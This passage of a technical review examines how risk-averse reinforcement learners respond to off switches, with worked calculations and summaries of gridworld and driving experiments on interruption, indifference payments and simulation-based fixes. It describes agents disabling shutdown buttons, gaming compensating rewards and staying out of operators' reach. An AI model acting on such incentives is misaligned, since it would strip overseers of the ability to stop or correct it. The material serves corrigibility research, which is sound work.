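Now suppose each step gives a reward of 1, so that a stop is bad for the learner. The first step always pays, and after each step the operator ends the episode with probability h. No source works this case through, so the numbers here are new. At h = 0.1 and h = 0.05, the scores are:

| Score | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 20 |
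| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | 1.525 |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 4.03 | 5.27 |
| Any of these, with γ = 1 − h and no real stops | 10 | 20 |

At a hazard of h = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are those that end after one step. At h = 0.05, the worst tenth consists of episodes that end after one step (5%), after two (4.75%) and a few that end after three (0.25%). Halving the hazard from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the objective by 10 for the learner that maximizes average return, by about 0.5 for the tail-focused learner and by 1.2 for the entropic learner. Each further halving doubles the average return but raises the entropic objective by no more than 1.4.

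So a tail focus weakens the incentive to make stops somewhat rarer. Removing them is another matter. To keep the returns finite, suppose the task ends after 50 steps anyway:

| Hazard | Average | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Entropic, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 39.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.002 | 47.6 | 26.3 | 11.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At a hazard of 0.002, the operator stops only 9% of episodes early. Removing this remaining hazard gains the average learner 2.4 and the tail-focused learner 23.7. The tail-focused learner's gain is larger by a factor of 1/α, as it is for a single rare interruption. The entropic learner, which is extremely cautious at this β, gains 38.4. A tail-focused learner therefore has more incentive to remove a switch that the operator rarely uses than to reduce the number of stops when the operator uses it often.

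Postponing the hazard is worth the same to a learner whatever its attitude to risk. If the learner can keep the switch from working for the first ten steps, every episode lasts ten steps longer (ignoring the 50-step limit), so the average, CVaR and entropic scores all rise by exactly 10.

The result also depends on the version of CVaR. Under nested CVaR, the value v of being in the task without a time limit satisfies v = 1 + (1 − h/α)v when h is no larger than α. The equation for an average learner has h in place of h/α. At α = 0.1, the nested learner therefore treats the hazard as ten times its actual size, and at h = 0.05 its score is 2. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 0.95 for the average learner. If the rewards are negative, the nested learner acts as if the stop will never come, so its score can be infinitely bad.

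The other versions give different results when the learner reaches the switch late. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 and the learner can't reach the switch until it has completed five steps. By then, more than a tenth of episodes have already ended, so nothing it does can improve the worst tenth as seen from the start. The pre-committed learner has already passed its target and gains nothing by disabling the switch. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note the same effect over long horizons in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. A learner that uses the fixed version judges the tail afresh, so disabling the switch raises its score for the remaining steps from about 1.5 to 45. A learner that maximizes the average also gains, from 18 to 45.

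This gives some protection against a learner that finds its switch late, but it doesn't help if the switch is within reach at the start, because a pre-committed plan to disable it would then capture the full gain.

An uncertain hazard widens the gap between the learners. With the two possible hazards from earlier, 0.01 and 0.19, and no time limit, the average return rises from 10 to 52.6, because the lenient operator allows very long episodes. The CVaR at 0.1 is still 1, since a tenth of episodes end after one step.

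### Training with a discount or with real stops

A risk-averse learner trained with discounting alone never treats termination as a risk, because its training data contain no early ends and discounting makes later rewards smaller but not uncertain. It also gains nothing from disabling its switch, because nothing it does changes γ. However, it doesn't prepare for being stopped early, as in the choice between 5 now and 10 later. A learner trained on episodes that actually end early does prepare for these stops, but it can also learn that the switch causes them.

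Adding a discount to data that already contains terminations doesn't remove the short episodes from the return distribution. With γ = 0.9 and a hazard of 0.1 per step, an episode that ends after one step still returns 1, and CVaR at 0.1 is still 1. A learner that maximizes average return counts the hazard twice, once through the terminations and once through the discount, and behaves as if it were 0.19.

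Discounting also makes an entropic learner less cautious over time, while a constant hazard does not. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, a 2023 overview, gives an example with two repeated gambles. The first pays 0 or 4 with equal chances. The second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise, so its average is lower but its worst case is better. The best discounted entropic policy plays the second gamble once, then always the first. Moghimi and colleagues prove that under discounting, smooth risk-averse objectives rank actions more and more like the average does as time passes. For the entropic measure, they also bound the loss from switching to a risk-neutral policy after T steps. With β = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.09 at T = 20. In a long discounted episode, a learner that looks risk-averse at the start may therefore respond to a late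 stop much as a risk-neutral learner would.

Moghimi and colleagues write that one use of discounting in standard reinforcement learning is to model unknown termination times. This use doesn't carry over to the risk-sensitive objectives in the rest of their paper, for the reason Su and colleagues give. Other researchers have argued for undiscounted models on broader grounds. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) points out that discounting is the special case where every state leads to an end state with probability 1 − γ, so it can't represent states where the system may run forever. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) calls total cost the most appropriate measure for many robotic tasks.

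Recent theory only partly covers termination that can come at any step. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that much of the research on learning efficiently with the entropic measure concerns episodic tasks, while a newer line concerns discounted ones. Ribera Borrell and colleagues study episodes whose length is random and depends on the policy, but their learner maximises average return. They show that one common form of the policy gradient needs an extra factor, the expected length of an episode. Leaving it out changes the effective learning rate whenever the learner's behaviour makes episodes longer or shorter, as avoiding interruption would.

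*Optimal Batching with Abandonment* (Wang and Pang, 2026) studies a risk-averse decision maker who can suffer losses at any step. Items arrive one at a time, and each may leave at random before the decision maker processes the batch. Processing has a fixed cost, which favours waiting for more items, but waiting risks losing those already there. In a regularised version of the problem, the risk-averse decision maker processes the batch at the same size as a risk-neutral one, or at a smaller size. A learner facing a constant hazard could similarly finish early and accept a lower return, without interfering with its off switch.

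## Changes to training meant to remove the incentive

A designer can try to train a learner so that it gains nothing by avoiding interruption. The main proposals come from work on learners that maximise average return. The calculations below for tail-focused learners are new.

### Paying for the loss

The oldest proposal is to compensate the learner for whatever the stop costs it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system that turns against humanity. A system that loses by the explosion has a reason to seize the detonator first, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the idea to changes of goal. At the moment of the change the learner receives

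payment = E(return under the old goal, had nothing changed) − E(return under the new goal)

When a stop ends the episode, the second term is 0, so the added reward equals the average return the learner would have collected by continuing.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) showed in *Corrigibility* that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the learner will give up other reward to prevent the button press. If it is too high, the learner will give up other reward to cause a press, and might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press the button. With the amount described above, a learner that maximises its average reward gives up nothing to make a press more or less likely.

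Suppose that when the operator steps in, the rest of the episode would have been worth 0 or 10 at even odds. The compensating reward for being stopped is 5, so a learner that maximizes expected reward is indifferent. A learner that uses CVaR at α = 0.5 values continuing at 0 and stopping at 5, so it would give up to 5 units of reward to be stopped. At α = 0.8 it would give up to 1.25, and an entropic learner with β = 0.1 would give up to 1.2.

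The error is always in this direction, because a risk-averse score is never higher than the average, and under CVaR or the entropic measure it is lower whenever the outcome is uncertain. Soares and colleagues note that a roughly correct payoff may be enough if manipulation itself loses the agent a lot of reward, but here the error can be as large as the whole payment.

### Finding the neutral payment

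The payment that leaves a risk-averse learner indifferent to interruption is its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that it scores the same as carrying on. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) defines the payment through the agent's "own valuation", meaning its estimate of expected reward rather than a certainty equivalent. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) also uses the agent's estimate of expected reward, and its proof covers only agents that maximise expected reward.

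Under nested CVaR, or the entropic risk measure without discounting, an agent has no incentive to avoid interruption if, when interrupted, it receives a reward equal to the certainty equivalent of its remaining return. That certainty equivalent is the score of the state where it was interrupted, and earlier states depend on a later state only through its score. Their scores therefore stay the same however likely interruption is.

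Pre-committed CVaR is harder because the neutral payment depends on the reward so far. Suppose the first half of an episode gives a reward of 0 or 6 with equal probability, the second half gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, and α = 0.6. The learner's target ν is then 10. If the operator stops the learner halfway when it has earned nothing, it ends 10 short of the target. Continuing would leave it 5 short on average, so the neutral payment is 5. If it has earned 6, stopping leaves it 4 short and continuing would leave it 2 short on average, so the neutral payment is 2. To set the payment, the operator would need to know the gap between the target and the reward so far, which *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) calls the learner's budget.

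Even these added rewards are neutral only while the target stays at 10. A learner that knows about them before the episode starts can lower its target to 8 and get itself stopped in every episode, which gives a CVaR of 5.5, compared with 4.2 without any stops.

Under fixed CVaR, which judges the tail afresh at every state, there may be no single payment that is neutral throughout an episode. Suppose half of all episodes are worth 10 for certain, and the rest reach a state where carrying on would yield 0 or 10 with equal probability, but the operator always stops the learner. At α = 0.5, the start of the episode scores 5 without the switch, so the neutral payment there is 5. In the uncertain state, carrying on scores 0, so the neutral payment is 0. A payment of 5 would therefore lead the learner to seek the stop once it reached the uncertain state, while with a payment of 0 it would give up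 as much as 5 at the start to disable the switch.

### When the learner can influence the payment

Soares and colleagues found a loophole that also affects learners that maximize average return. A coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. When the button is pressed, the agent receives the average return from the cases without a press. Once the arm exists, those cases are all heads, so the agent gets 10 either way. Building the arm raises the average return by 5, from 5 to 10. A learner with α = 0.5 gains 10, because the worst half of its outcomes rises from 0 to 10.

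Calculating the payment after the coin has landed closes this loophole, because continuing after tails is worth 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke's payment does this, since it uses the history up to the change. Switching to the certainty equivalent doesn't close the loophole, because a guaranteed 10 has a certainty equivalent of 10.

An indifferent learner also has no reason to keep the switch working. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent system might dismantle the button for raw materials. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent would not make even the slightest sacrifice to ensure that machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

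### Learning as if the episode had continued

The learner can also treat a stop as a gap in its data. Q-learning already updates one estimate from another, which is called bootstrapping. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it should go on doing so when a time limit cuts an episode short. Their target for an update is

- r, if the episode reached an end that belongs to the task
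- r + γ v(s′), if anything else cut it off

where v(s′) is the estimated value of the last state reached. They say the method suits any early ending that the environment didn't cause, so a designer can apply it to an operator's stop. In the warehouse example from the first section, ending the episode at the door gave a target of 0 for the walk there. With this rule the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as Q-learning's target after an override.

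Pardo and colleagues tested the rule on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and a cut-off after three steps. An ordinary Q-learner always headed for the nearest goal, while one that bootstrapped at the cut-off headed for the more valuable goal. A simulated one-legged robot trained with the rule on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for training environments, now reports natural ends and time-outs as separate signals.

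*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which an expert could trigger an emergency stop while a policy was being fine-tuned. When the training code recorded these stops as natural ends, the policy learned to avoid them even though the fine-tuning reward was always zero, and its success rate collapsed. The paper's method therefore records a stop as a cut-off and still uses the next state in the update. The test is the clearest evidence that the way stops are recorded can create the incentive by itself, though the learner optimized average return.

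The rule works only if the estimate for the last state is accurate. If the operator stops the learner on every visit to a state, the learner never observes what follows that state, and the update relies on its initial estimate.

### What a tail-focused learner must carry over

A learner that estimates average returns stores v(s′) as a single number, and a distributional learner that uses this number misestimates the tail of its returns. Suppose a state always leads to one where the rest of the episode is worth 0 or 10 at even odds, with no discounting. If the operator cuts off one in five episodes there and the learner records each of those as 5, the first state's CVaR at 0.5 rises from 0 to 1, and it approaches 5 as the share of cut-offs approaches 100%. The learner would come to treat frequent interruption as protection against low returns.

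To avoid this, the learner has to copy the whole distribution from the last state, turning each possible return z into r + γz. Half the copied outcomes are then 0 and half are 10, and the CVaR stays at 0 however often the operator steps in. Some objectives need less:

| Objective | What the update must carry over from the last state |
|---|---|
| Average | Its average return |
| Nested CVaR | Its nested CVaR score |
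| Entropic, no discounting | Its entropic score |
| Fixed CVaR | Its whole distribution of returns |
| Pre-committed CVaR | The average shortfall expected from there, given the reward still lacking |

For example, suppose an operator interrupts a pre-committed learner that is 10 short of its target and would have had an equal chance of earning 0 or 10 more. The learner should record a shortfall of 5, the average of the two possible shortfalls. If the episode had ended naturally at that point, the shortfall would be 10.

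Copying the distribution doesn't help if the operator knows something the learner doesn't. Suppose one run in ten from the last state would crash, for a return of −20, and the others would return 10. The operator can see oil on the floor that the robot's sensors miss, and stops nine out of ten of the runs that would crash. Among the runs that continue, only one in 91 crashes. The learner then overestimates the average only modestly, at 9.7 instead of 7, but it estimates the CVaR at α = 0.1 as 6.7 instead of −20. A risk-averse robot using that estimate would head for the oil.

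Learners that train on the returns of whole episodes need a different fix. Pardo and colleagues note that REINFORCE uses complete returns and doesn't bootstrap. The policy gradient for CVaR does the same. A designer could complete each interrupted episode by adding a random draw from a learned distribution of the return that would have followed. Adding the average of that distribution instead would move many of these episodes out of the low-return tail that CVaR measures.

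### Continuing in a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) let an interrupted learner finish its episode in a simulation of its task. When the operator presses the button, the software disconnects the learner from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to the simulation, where it continues to collect reward. The operator can then move the real robot to safety. Riedl and Harrison prefer this to giving the learner a compensating reward, which they consider hard to set at the right size and attach to the right states.

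Returning control is the difficult part, because the robot may now be far from its task and the learner would lose reward on the way back. In Riedl and Harrison's method, the software therefore copies the learner when the operator releases the button. The copy drives the robot without learning, while the original keeps learning in the simulation. Once the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the learner has seen, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original.

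The test used a Q-learner on a small grid, where one cell gave a reward of 10 per step and every other cell gave −1. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button, which moved the learner away from the high-reward cell. The learner could disable the button by going to it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Total reward per trial | Disabled the button? |
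|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The total for the simulation with gradual return includes simulated reward, since the robot spent 263 steps of the trial away from the rewarding cell or on its way back. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because the learner had not yet discovered its incentive to disable the button. Immediate return reduced its total by 209 points, while disabling the button reduced it by only 22 in the ordinary condition. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for the other cells, the learner with immediate return disabled the button every time, while the one with gradual return still did not.

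If the simulation matches the real task exactly, the method also works for a tail-focused learner. A stop then doesn't change the distribution of returns, or any score that depends only on that distribution, such as pre-committed CVaR. The operator doesn't need to calculate a compensating reward.

But the virtual task must also match the real one in its rare events. Riedl and Harrison warn that a learner may avoid the button if the virtual task is harder than the real one, and seek it if the virtual task is easier. Suppose 2% of real episodes end in a crash with a return of −20, the rest return 10, and the simulation leaves out crashes. The simulation is then better by 0.6 for a learner that maximizes average return and by 6 for one with α = 0.1. Simulators are probably least accurate about rare accidents, which affect the second learner most.

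Riedl and Harrison offer no proof that the method works in general. They assume that the learner can't tell the simulation from the real world, and can't inspect or change the software that switches between them. Armstrong had argued against a related approach, in which the system believes that nobody will ever press the button. He thought that giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

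### Deleting interrupted episodes

The simplest change is to discard every episode in which the operator stepped in. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias, and cite an example from *removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* in which deletion doubles the estimate for the worse of two actions from γ/3 to 2γ/3, above the better action's γ/2. The bias can remain even if the operator steps in slightly less than every time.

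A tail-focused learner is more exposed, because an operator who steps in when an accident is near removes from the data the outcomes that CVaR is meant to measure. Stops at random times can have a similar effect. Suppose each step costs 1, and a short cut takes 5 steps 90% of the time and 40 steps otherwise. The operator ends the episode with probability 0.05 at each step, regardless of what the learner does. About 77% of the 5-step trips finish, but only 13% of the 40-step trips do. After the interrupted trips are deleted, 40-step trips make up 1.8% of the data instead of 10%.

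With deletion, the short cut's average return looks like −5.6 instead of −8.5, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 looks like −11.3 instead of −40. If the alternative is a safe route that always takes 12 steps, a learner that maximizes average return takes the short cut with or without deletion. One that maximizes CVaR should take the safe route, but deletion makes the short cut look slightly better.

A designer who knew the hazard could correct the shares by weighting each surviving episode by the inverse of its chance of survival. The post on deletion mentions such a correction and says that problems remain. One problem in this example is that, out of 1,000 trips by the short cut, about 13 long ones survive, and the whole estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1 depends on them.

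## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Researchers have tested off switches on learners that maximise average return, and have tested tail-focused learners in worlds where an episode can end badly or the learner can quit. A preliminary literature search found no experiment that gives a tail-focused learner an off switch, though one may exist. The results given below for tail-focused learners in off-switch worlds are therefore calculated, and the calculations are new unless a source is named.

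### A switch in a warehouse

The best-known test of interruption is one of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues, small boards on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent has to reach a goal by crossing a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where it sometimes needs to be turned off so that it doesn't hit other workers. Half the time, entering a certain corridor cell interrupts the agent, and it stays there until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, but that route is longer.

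The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step and 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour past the button adds four. The direct route then returns 40 without an interruption and −100 with one, which averages −30, while the detour always returns 36. The interruption is an override, because the episode continues and the agent still loses 1 per step.

Leike and colleagues also score the agent on a performance measure that it never sees. This measure equals the reward in episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores 40 and the detour 36. An agent that presses the button therefore earns more reward but scores lower on this measure. They call the measure an imperfect version of the 2016 definition. The measure can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted, and training on it could introduce a bias.

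Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network learners for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the 2016 theorems predict. They ran each learner 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable.

Rainbow's good behaviour in "AI Safety Gridworlds" depended on its setup. When the interruption replaces the agent's move left with a move up into a wall, Rainbow has to update its estimate for "up", which required a change to the code. The researchers also switched off a standard feature that adds up the rewards from several executed steps before using an estimate. With three-step sums, Rainbow learned some on-policy behaviour in another of the paper's worlds. In the warehouse, such sums would include steps spent stuck in the corridor, so a standard Rainbow might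 well learn to press the button.

Rainbow learns a distribution of returns for each action but chooses by the average. Choosing by CVaR instead would make it a fixed-CVaR learner, which re-evaluates the tail at every state. The change should make no difference in this world. The only sources of chance are the interruption and the learner's own exploration, and the update leaves out both. Each action then has a single possible return, so its CVaR equals its average and the learner leaves the button alone.

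A CVaR policy gradient could also leave the button alone, but only because of a tail barrier, where the worst returns are all identical and the agent stops learning. At α = 0.1 the barrier holds as long as more than a tenth of episodes end in an interruption, since those all return −100. Interruptions fall below a tenth only if the policy already presses the button in more than 80% of episodes. The problem is worse early in training, because an episode in which an untrained agent wanders for 100 steps also returns −100.

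### Whisky, and the opposite mistake

In another world from the same suite, the agent heads for a gold coin worth 50 and can drink a flask of whisky on the way for an extra 5. Drinking makes it act at random 90% of the time from then on, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. Here the agent should take this change in its behaviour into account when deciding whether to drink.

Langlois and Everitt ran four learners in both worlds:

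| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every learner makes exactly one mistake, as the theory predicts. Q-learning could behave correctly in both worlds if the designer logged attempted actions in the whisky world and executed actions in the off-switch world.

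The captions report 15 runs per learner and 100 million training steps, while the appendix describes 10 runs of 10 million steps. Each learner reached the same final policy in all its runs. Virtual Sarsa's result is the least certain, because its average probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute the rise to instability from a fixed learning rate, and they saw runs move back and forth between the two strategies. They used a fixed rate because the effect of a permanent interruption on reward propagated extremely slowly with the usual declining rate.

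They also altered the worlds slightly. In the original warehouse, whether the agent can leave the corridor cell depends on what happened when it entered, which a learner that sees only its position can't tell. They added a cell below the corridor cell, and an interrupted agent goes to this new cell and always stays there. They shrank the whisky board to eight cells and biased the drunken moves away from the coin, since random moves do little harm on a small board.

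A tail-focused learner that takes changed actions into account should avoid the whisky at least as readily as Empirical Sarsa does, because drinking makes its return less predictable as well as lower on average. For the same reason, it should disable the switch more readily than Empirical Sarsa does. Caution would therefore improve its behaviour in the whisky world but worsen it in the world with the switch.

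Leike and colleagues recommend risk-sensitive learning for two other worlds in their suite. In one, a bridge over lava shifts by a cell between training and testing. Both of their learners had average returns below −70 after the shift, and the paper suggests a risk-sensitive policy that keeps as far as possible from the lava. The other is an island where a robot breaks if it enters the water. Both learners entered the water more than 100 times during training. Risk aversion might thus solve one problem in the suite and aggravate another, but the paper reports no tests of a risk-sensitive learner on either.

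### Worlds where the learner can quit

Gagne and Dayan designed a gridworld to separate the three versions of CVaR. The agent starts in the top left corner. It receives a reward of 3 for leaving the board on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, which is in effect quitting, and −15 for falling off the bottom. The agent may slip down a row on each move, and is twice as likely to slip when moving right as when moving left.

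At α = 0.18 the best policies differ:

- Pre-committed CVaR, which judges the tail once from the start, heads for the 3 from every cell, even in the bottom row.
- Fixed CVaR sets out for the 3 but turns back towards the left exit if it slips to a lower row.
- Nested CVaR, which applies the measure at every step, heads for the left exit from the start.

At much higher or lower levels of α the three tend to agree, and either all quit or all press on.

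Under pre-committed CVaR at α = 0.18, an agent that began its episode in the bottom row would quit, but an agent that slips there from the top row continues. For the second agent, the bottom row is already among the worst outcomes as seen from the start, and within those outcomes a chance of the 3 is worth the extra risk. Two agents with the same objective can therefore act differently in the same cell because their episodes began in different places. If an experimenter tests an off switch by placing a trained agent next to it, the agent may behave in ways it would not if it had arrived there during a task.

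In the gridworld, unlike with an off switch, the agent itself decides to leave, and it knows the penalty for leaving. A one-step version shows how much the size of that penalty matters. Suppose the agent can either quit, for a return of −2, or try for a return of 3 and fall with probability f. An agent that maximises average return tries if f is below 28%, while one that maximises CVaR at α = 0.18 tries only if f is below 5%. If the fall is replaced by an operator who ends the episode with a return of 0, both agents try however often the operator steps in, because 0 is better than −2. If quitting also returned 0, the CVaR agent would have no reason to prefer trying over quitting once the operator stopped it in at least 18% of episodes.

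Gagne and Dayan calculated these policies from the known probabilities, so the gridworld shows the best policy under each objective, not what a learner would find. They intended it for experiments with people, and they suggest letting participants buy insurance at the outset against unlucky slips. This would suit a study of interruption. The most that a learner would pay for insurance against being stopped is the price calculated in the section on single interruptions.

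Their work on human choices fitted a model with CVaR to 792 people who chose repeatedly between options with changing odds. The model described about 40% of them better than one based on averages, and many of those were strongly risk-averse. In a simulation, the model began with a familiar option that stopped giving rewards. It switched to the alternative on trial 10 at α = 1, and on trials 11, 12 and 13 at lower levels of α. The more risk-averse versions stayed longer because they had less information about the alternative. A tail-focused learner that accounts for its own uncertainty might likewise leave a button alone because it has rarely tried it, and an experimenter could mistake this for indifference to being stopped.

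### A gambler who can keep the money

Su and colleagues studied a gambler who starts with between 1 and 7 units of money, each amount equally likely. The gambler chooses how much to bet and wins that amount with probability 0.68 or loses it otherwise. The game ends when the gambler quits, reaches 7 or goes broke. Quitting pays whatever the gambler holds, and going broke costs 1.

The best policies computed for entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a tail score related to the entropic measure, vary with α. At α = 0.2, the gambler always quits immediately. At α = 0.4, it bets one unit at a time and quits when it has one left. At α = 0.7 and 0.9, it plays until it has 7 or nothing.

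It would be natural to conclude that a sufficiently risk-averse learner simply stops, but the choice of risk measure matters as much as the level. Scoring three simple policies at α = 0.2 gives:

| Policy | Average | EVaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 4 | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Bet one unit at a time, quit with one left | 5.44 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet one unit at a time until 7 or broke | 6.03 | −0.25 | 2.13 |

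Under EVaR the gambler should quit, as Su and colleagues found, but under CVaR at the same α it should never quit. Playing to the end leaves it broke in about 12% of games, so the worst fifth of its games mixes those losses with wins of 7 and averages 2.13. If it quits at once it never goes broke, but the worst fifth of games are then those it started with 1 or 2, which average at most 2. EVaR gives the small chance of ruin far more weight than CVaR does at this α. At α = 0.1, the worst games when playing to the end are all losses, so playing to the end has a CVaR of −1, compared with 1 for quitting at once.

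The gambler's exit is also unusually generous, because the gambler keeps all its money when it quits. Suppose it holds 6 and can place one more bet of one unit before quitting. Betting would leave it with 6.36 on average, so a gambler that maximises its average winnings bets. If an operator ended one game in ten during the bet and took the money, the average would fall to 5.72, and the same gambler would quit to keep its 6. If the operator let it keep the 6, it would still bet. A learner's willingness to quit in such a world therefore shows that the exit pays well enough, but is little evidence of how the learner would respond if somebody else ended the game on other terms.

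### When training overlooks success

The policies in the two previous worlds are exact solutions. But Greenberg and colleagues found that training on CVaR can fail to find the best policy even when the agent regularly follows it. In their maze with the toll-charging guard, an agent trained with the standard CVaR policy gradient took the long route, the best one at α = 0.05, in up to half of its training episodes. Those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so they did not influence the policy.

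In most training steps, the agent neither met the guard nor reached the goal in the worst episodes, all of which returned −32. At one stage, such episodes made up 90% of the total. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", and larger batches do not fix it. Starting from a policy trained to maximize average return does not help either, because that policy takes the short route.

Their remedy has two parts, and they tested each separately:

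| Training method | Result in the maze |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the average | Takes the short route |
| Standard policy gradient for CVaR | Fails to learn the long route |
| CVaR, with α lowered gradually from 1 | Takes the short route |
| CVaR, with extra training on costly guards | Fails to learn the long route |
| CVaR, with both changes | Takes the long route |

Lowering α gradually is not enough by itself, because the learner is less cautious early on and settles on the short route. Extra training on high-penalty guards restores the caution. A program that controls the simulation's conditions provides this training by finding the conditions with the lowest returns and sampling them more often.

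In the maze, this program raised the guard's toll early in training, then drifted back to ordinary conditions once the agent had learned the long route, because the guard no longer affected the agent's return. If an off switch replaced the guard, the same drift might warn that the agent had found a way around the operator.

The maze still differs from an off switch, because the guard only charges a toll, which varies, and the episode goes on.

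Another of their tasks resembles the choice between paying a regular price and risking a rare loss. The learner rents computer servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surge. A learner trained on average return kept 4 servers and coped badly with the surges. The standard CVaR learner kept 8 at all times, and the improved one kept 5 and added more when a surge came. Both CVaR learners paid for extra servers in every episode to protect against surges, but the improved learner's approach was much cheaper because it could respond after a surge had begun. A learner that can act only before an operator intervenes doesn't have that option.

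### Crashes that end the episode

Driving simulations come closer to interruption, because a crash usually ends the trip. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a motorway. The car receives a reward of −50 for a collision, between 10 and 60 for completing the manoeuvre, depending on speed, and 0 for running out of time. A single network takes α as an input, so the same car can drive cautiously or boldly. The car uses the same α throughout a trip, which makes it a fixed-CVaR learner.

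In the left turn, the car at α = 0.02 completed every trial without a collision, even in faster and denser traffic than it had trained in. At α = 1 it crashed in 15% to 26% of trials. The merge went differently. At α = 0.02 the car succeeded every time under its training conditions, but in six harder settings, with 100 trials each, it hardly ever merged:

| Learner | Collisions | Completed merges |
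|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG, trained on average return | 1–5% | 95–99% |

The most cautious car avoided collisions mainly by not merging, which can be the correct choice under its objective. A car that crashes in 2% of trials and merges in all the others has a CVaR of −50 at α = 0.02, while a car that never merges has a CVaR of 0. Tang and colleagues had first tried to make an ordinary learner safer by raising the collision penalty to as much as 1,000, and those cars often did not try to merge either.

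The α labels in this experiment may not match the levels of risk aversion used. The network estimates the average and standard deviation of the return and treats the return as normally distributed, so CVaR is the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. At α = 0.02 the multiple should be 2.42, but the formula that Tang and colleagues print gives 0.79, which corresponds to the average of the worst 51% of outcomes. At α = 1 the multiple should be 0, but the formula gives 0.29. If their code follows the printed formula, the car labelled α = 0.02 was much less risk-averse than it should have been, and the learner labelled α = 1 did not maximise its average return.

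Nobody stops the car in these tests, but the payoffs suggest how it would respond to an off switch. Suppose an operator could end a trip with a return of 0, the same as running out of time. In the hard merges, the cautious car already gets 0 nearly every time, so it would gain almost nothing by disabling the switch. The same network succeeds every time in the left turn, where a stop would be its worst outcome. If stops happened in 2% of left-turn trips, a true CVaR learner at α = 0.02 would give up nearly its whole reward of 10 to 60 to prevent them.

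Greenberg and colleagues also tested a driving task in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader picks a new manoeuvre 20 times, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time. About 4% of trips therefore include an emergency stop, so at α = 0.01 the worst 1% of trips, which the learner optimises for, can all be trips with emergency stops. Their improved method cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods. The car kept a longer distance from the leader, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral car had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral one even on CVaR.

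These gains come from changing how the car drives on every trip, and a learner would likewise change its routine behavior to reduce its exposure to an off switch it can't predict. A longer following distance has little downside and harms nobody, but the equivalent for an off switch might be staying out of the operator's reach.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, trained a learner to maximise its average return while keeping its CVaR above a threshold. They tested the method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which several standard tasks end when the robot falls. They report that it earned more reward than common on-policy methods and earlier CVaR methods, and coped better when they disturbed the robot's movements or observations.

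They also prove a lower bound on the average return achievable under the constraint, but the bound is loose. Suppose no episode can return more than 100 and the constraint concerns the worst 10% of episodes. If the best unconstrained policy averages 95, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 50 under the constraint. If it averages 90, the guaranteed minimum is 0.

The method adjusts the threshold during training according to recent returns. If an operator often stopped the robot, returns would drop, and the threshold might drop enough for the robot to meet it despite the stops. With a fixed threshold, the robot would have to prevent enough stops to meet it. The same constrained learner could therefore respond quite differently to an off switch depending on whether its threshold adapts. The robot's falls don't show how it would respond to an off switch, because a fall is its own failure,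 which the designers want it to learn to avoid.

### Joining the two kinds of test

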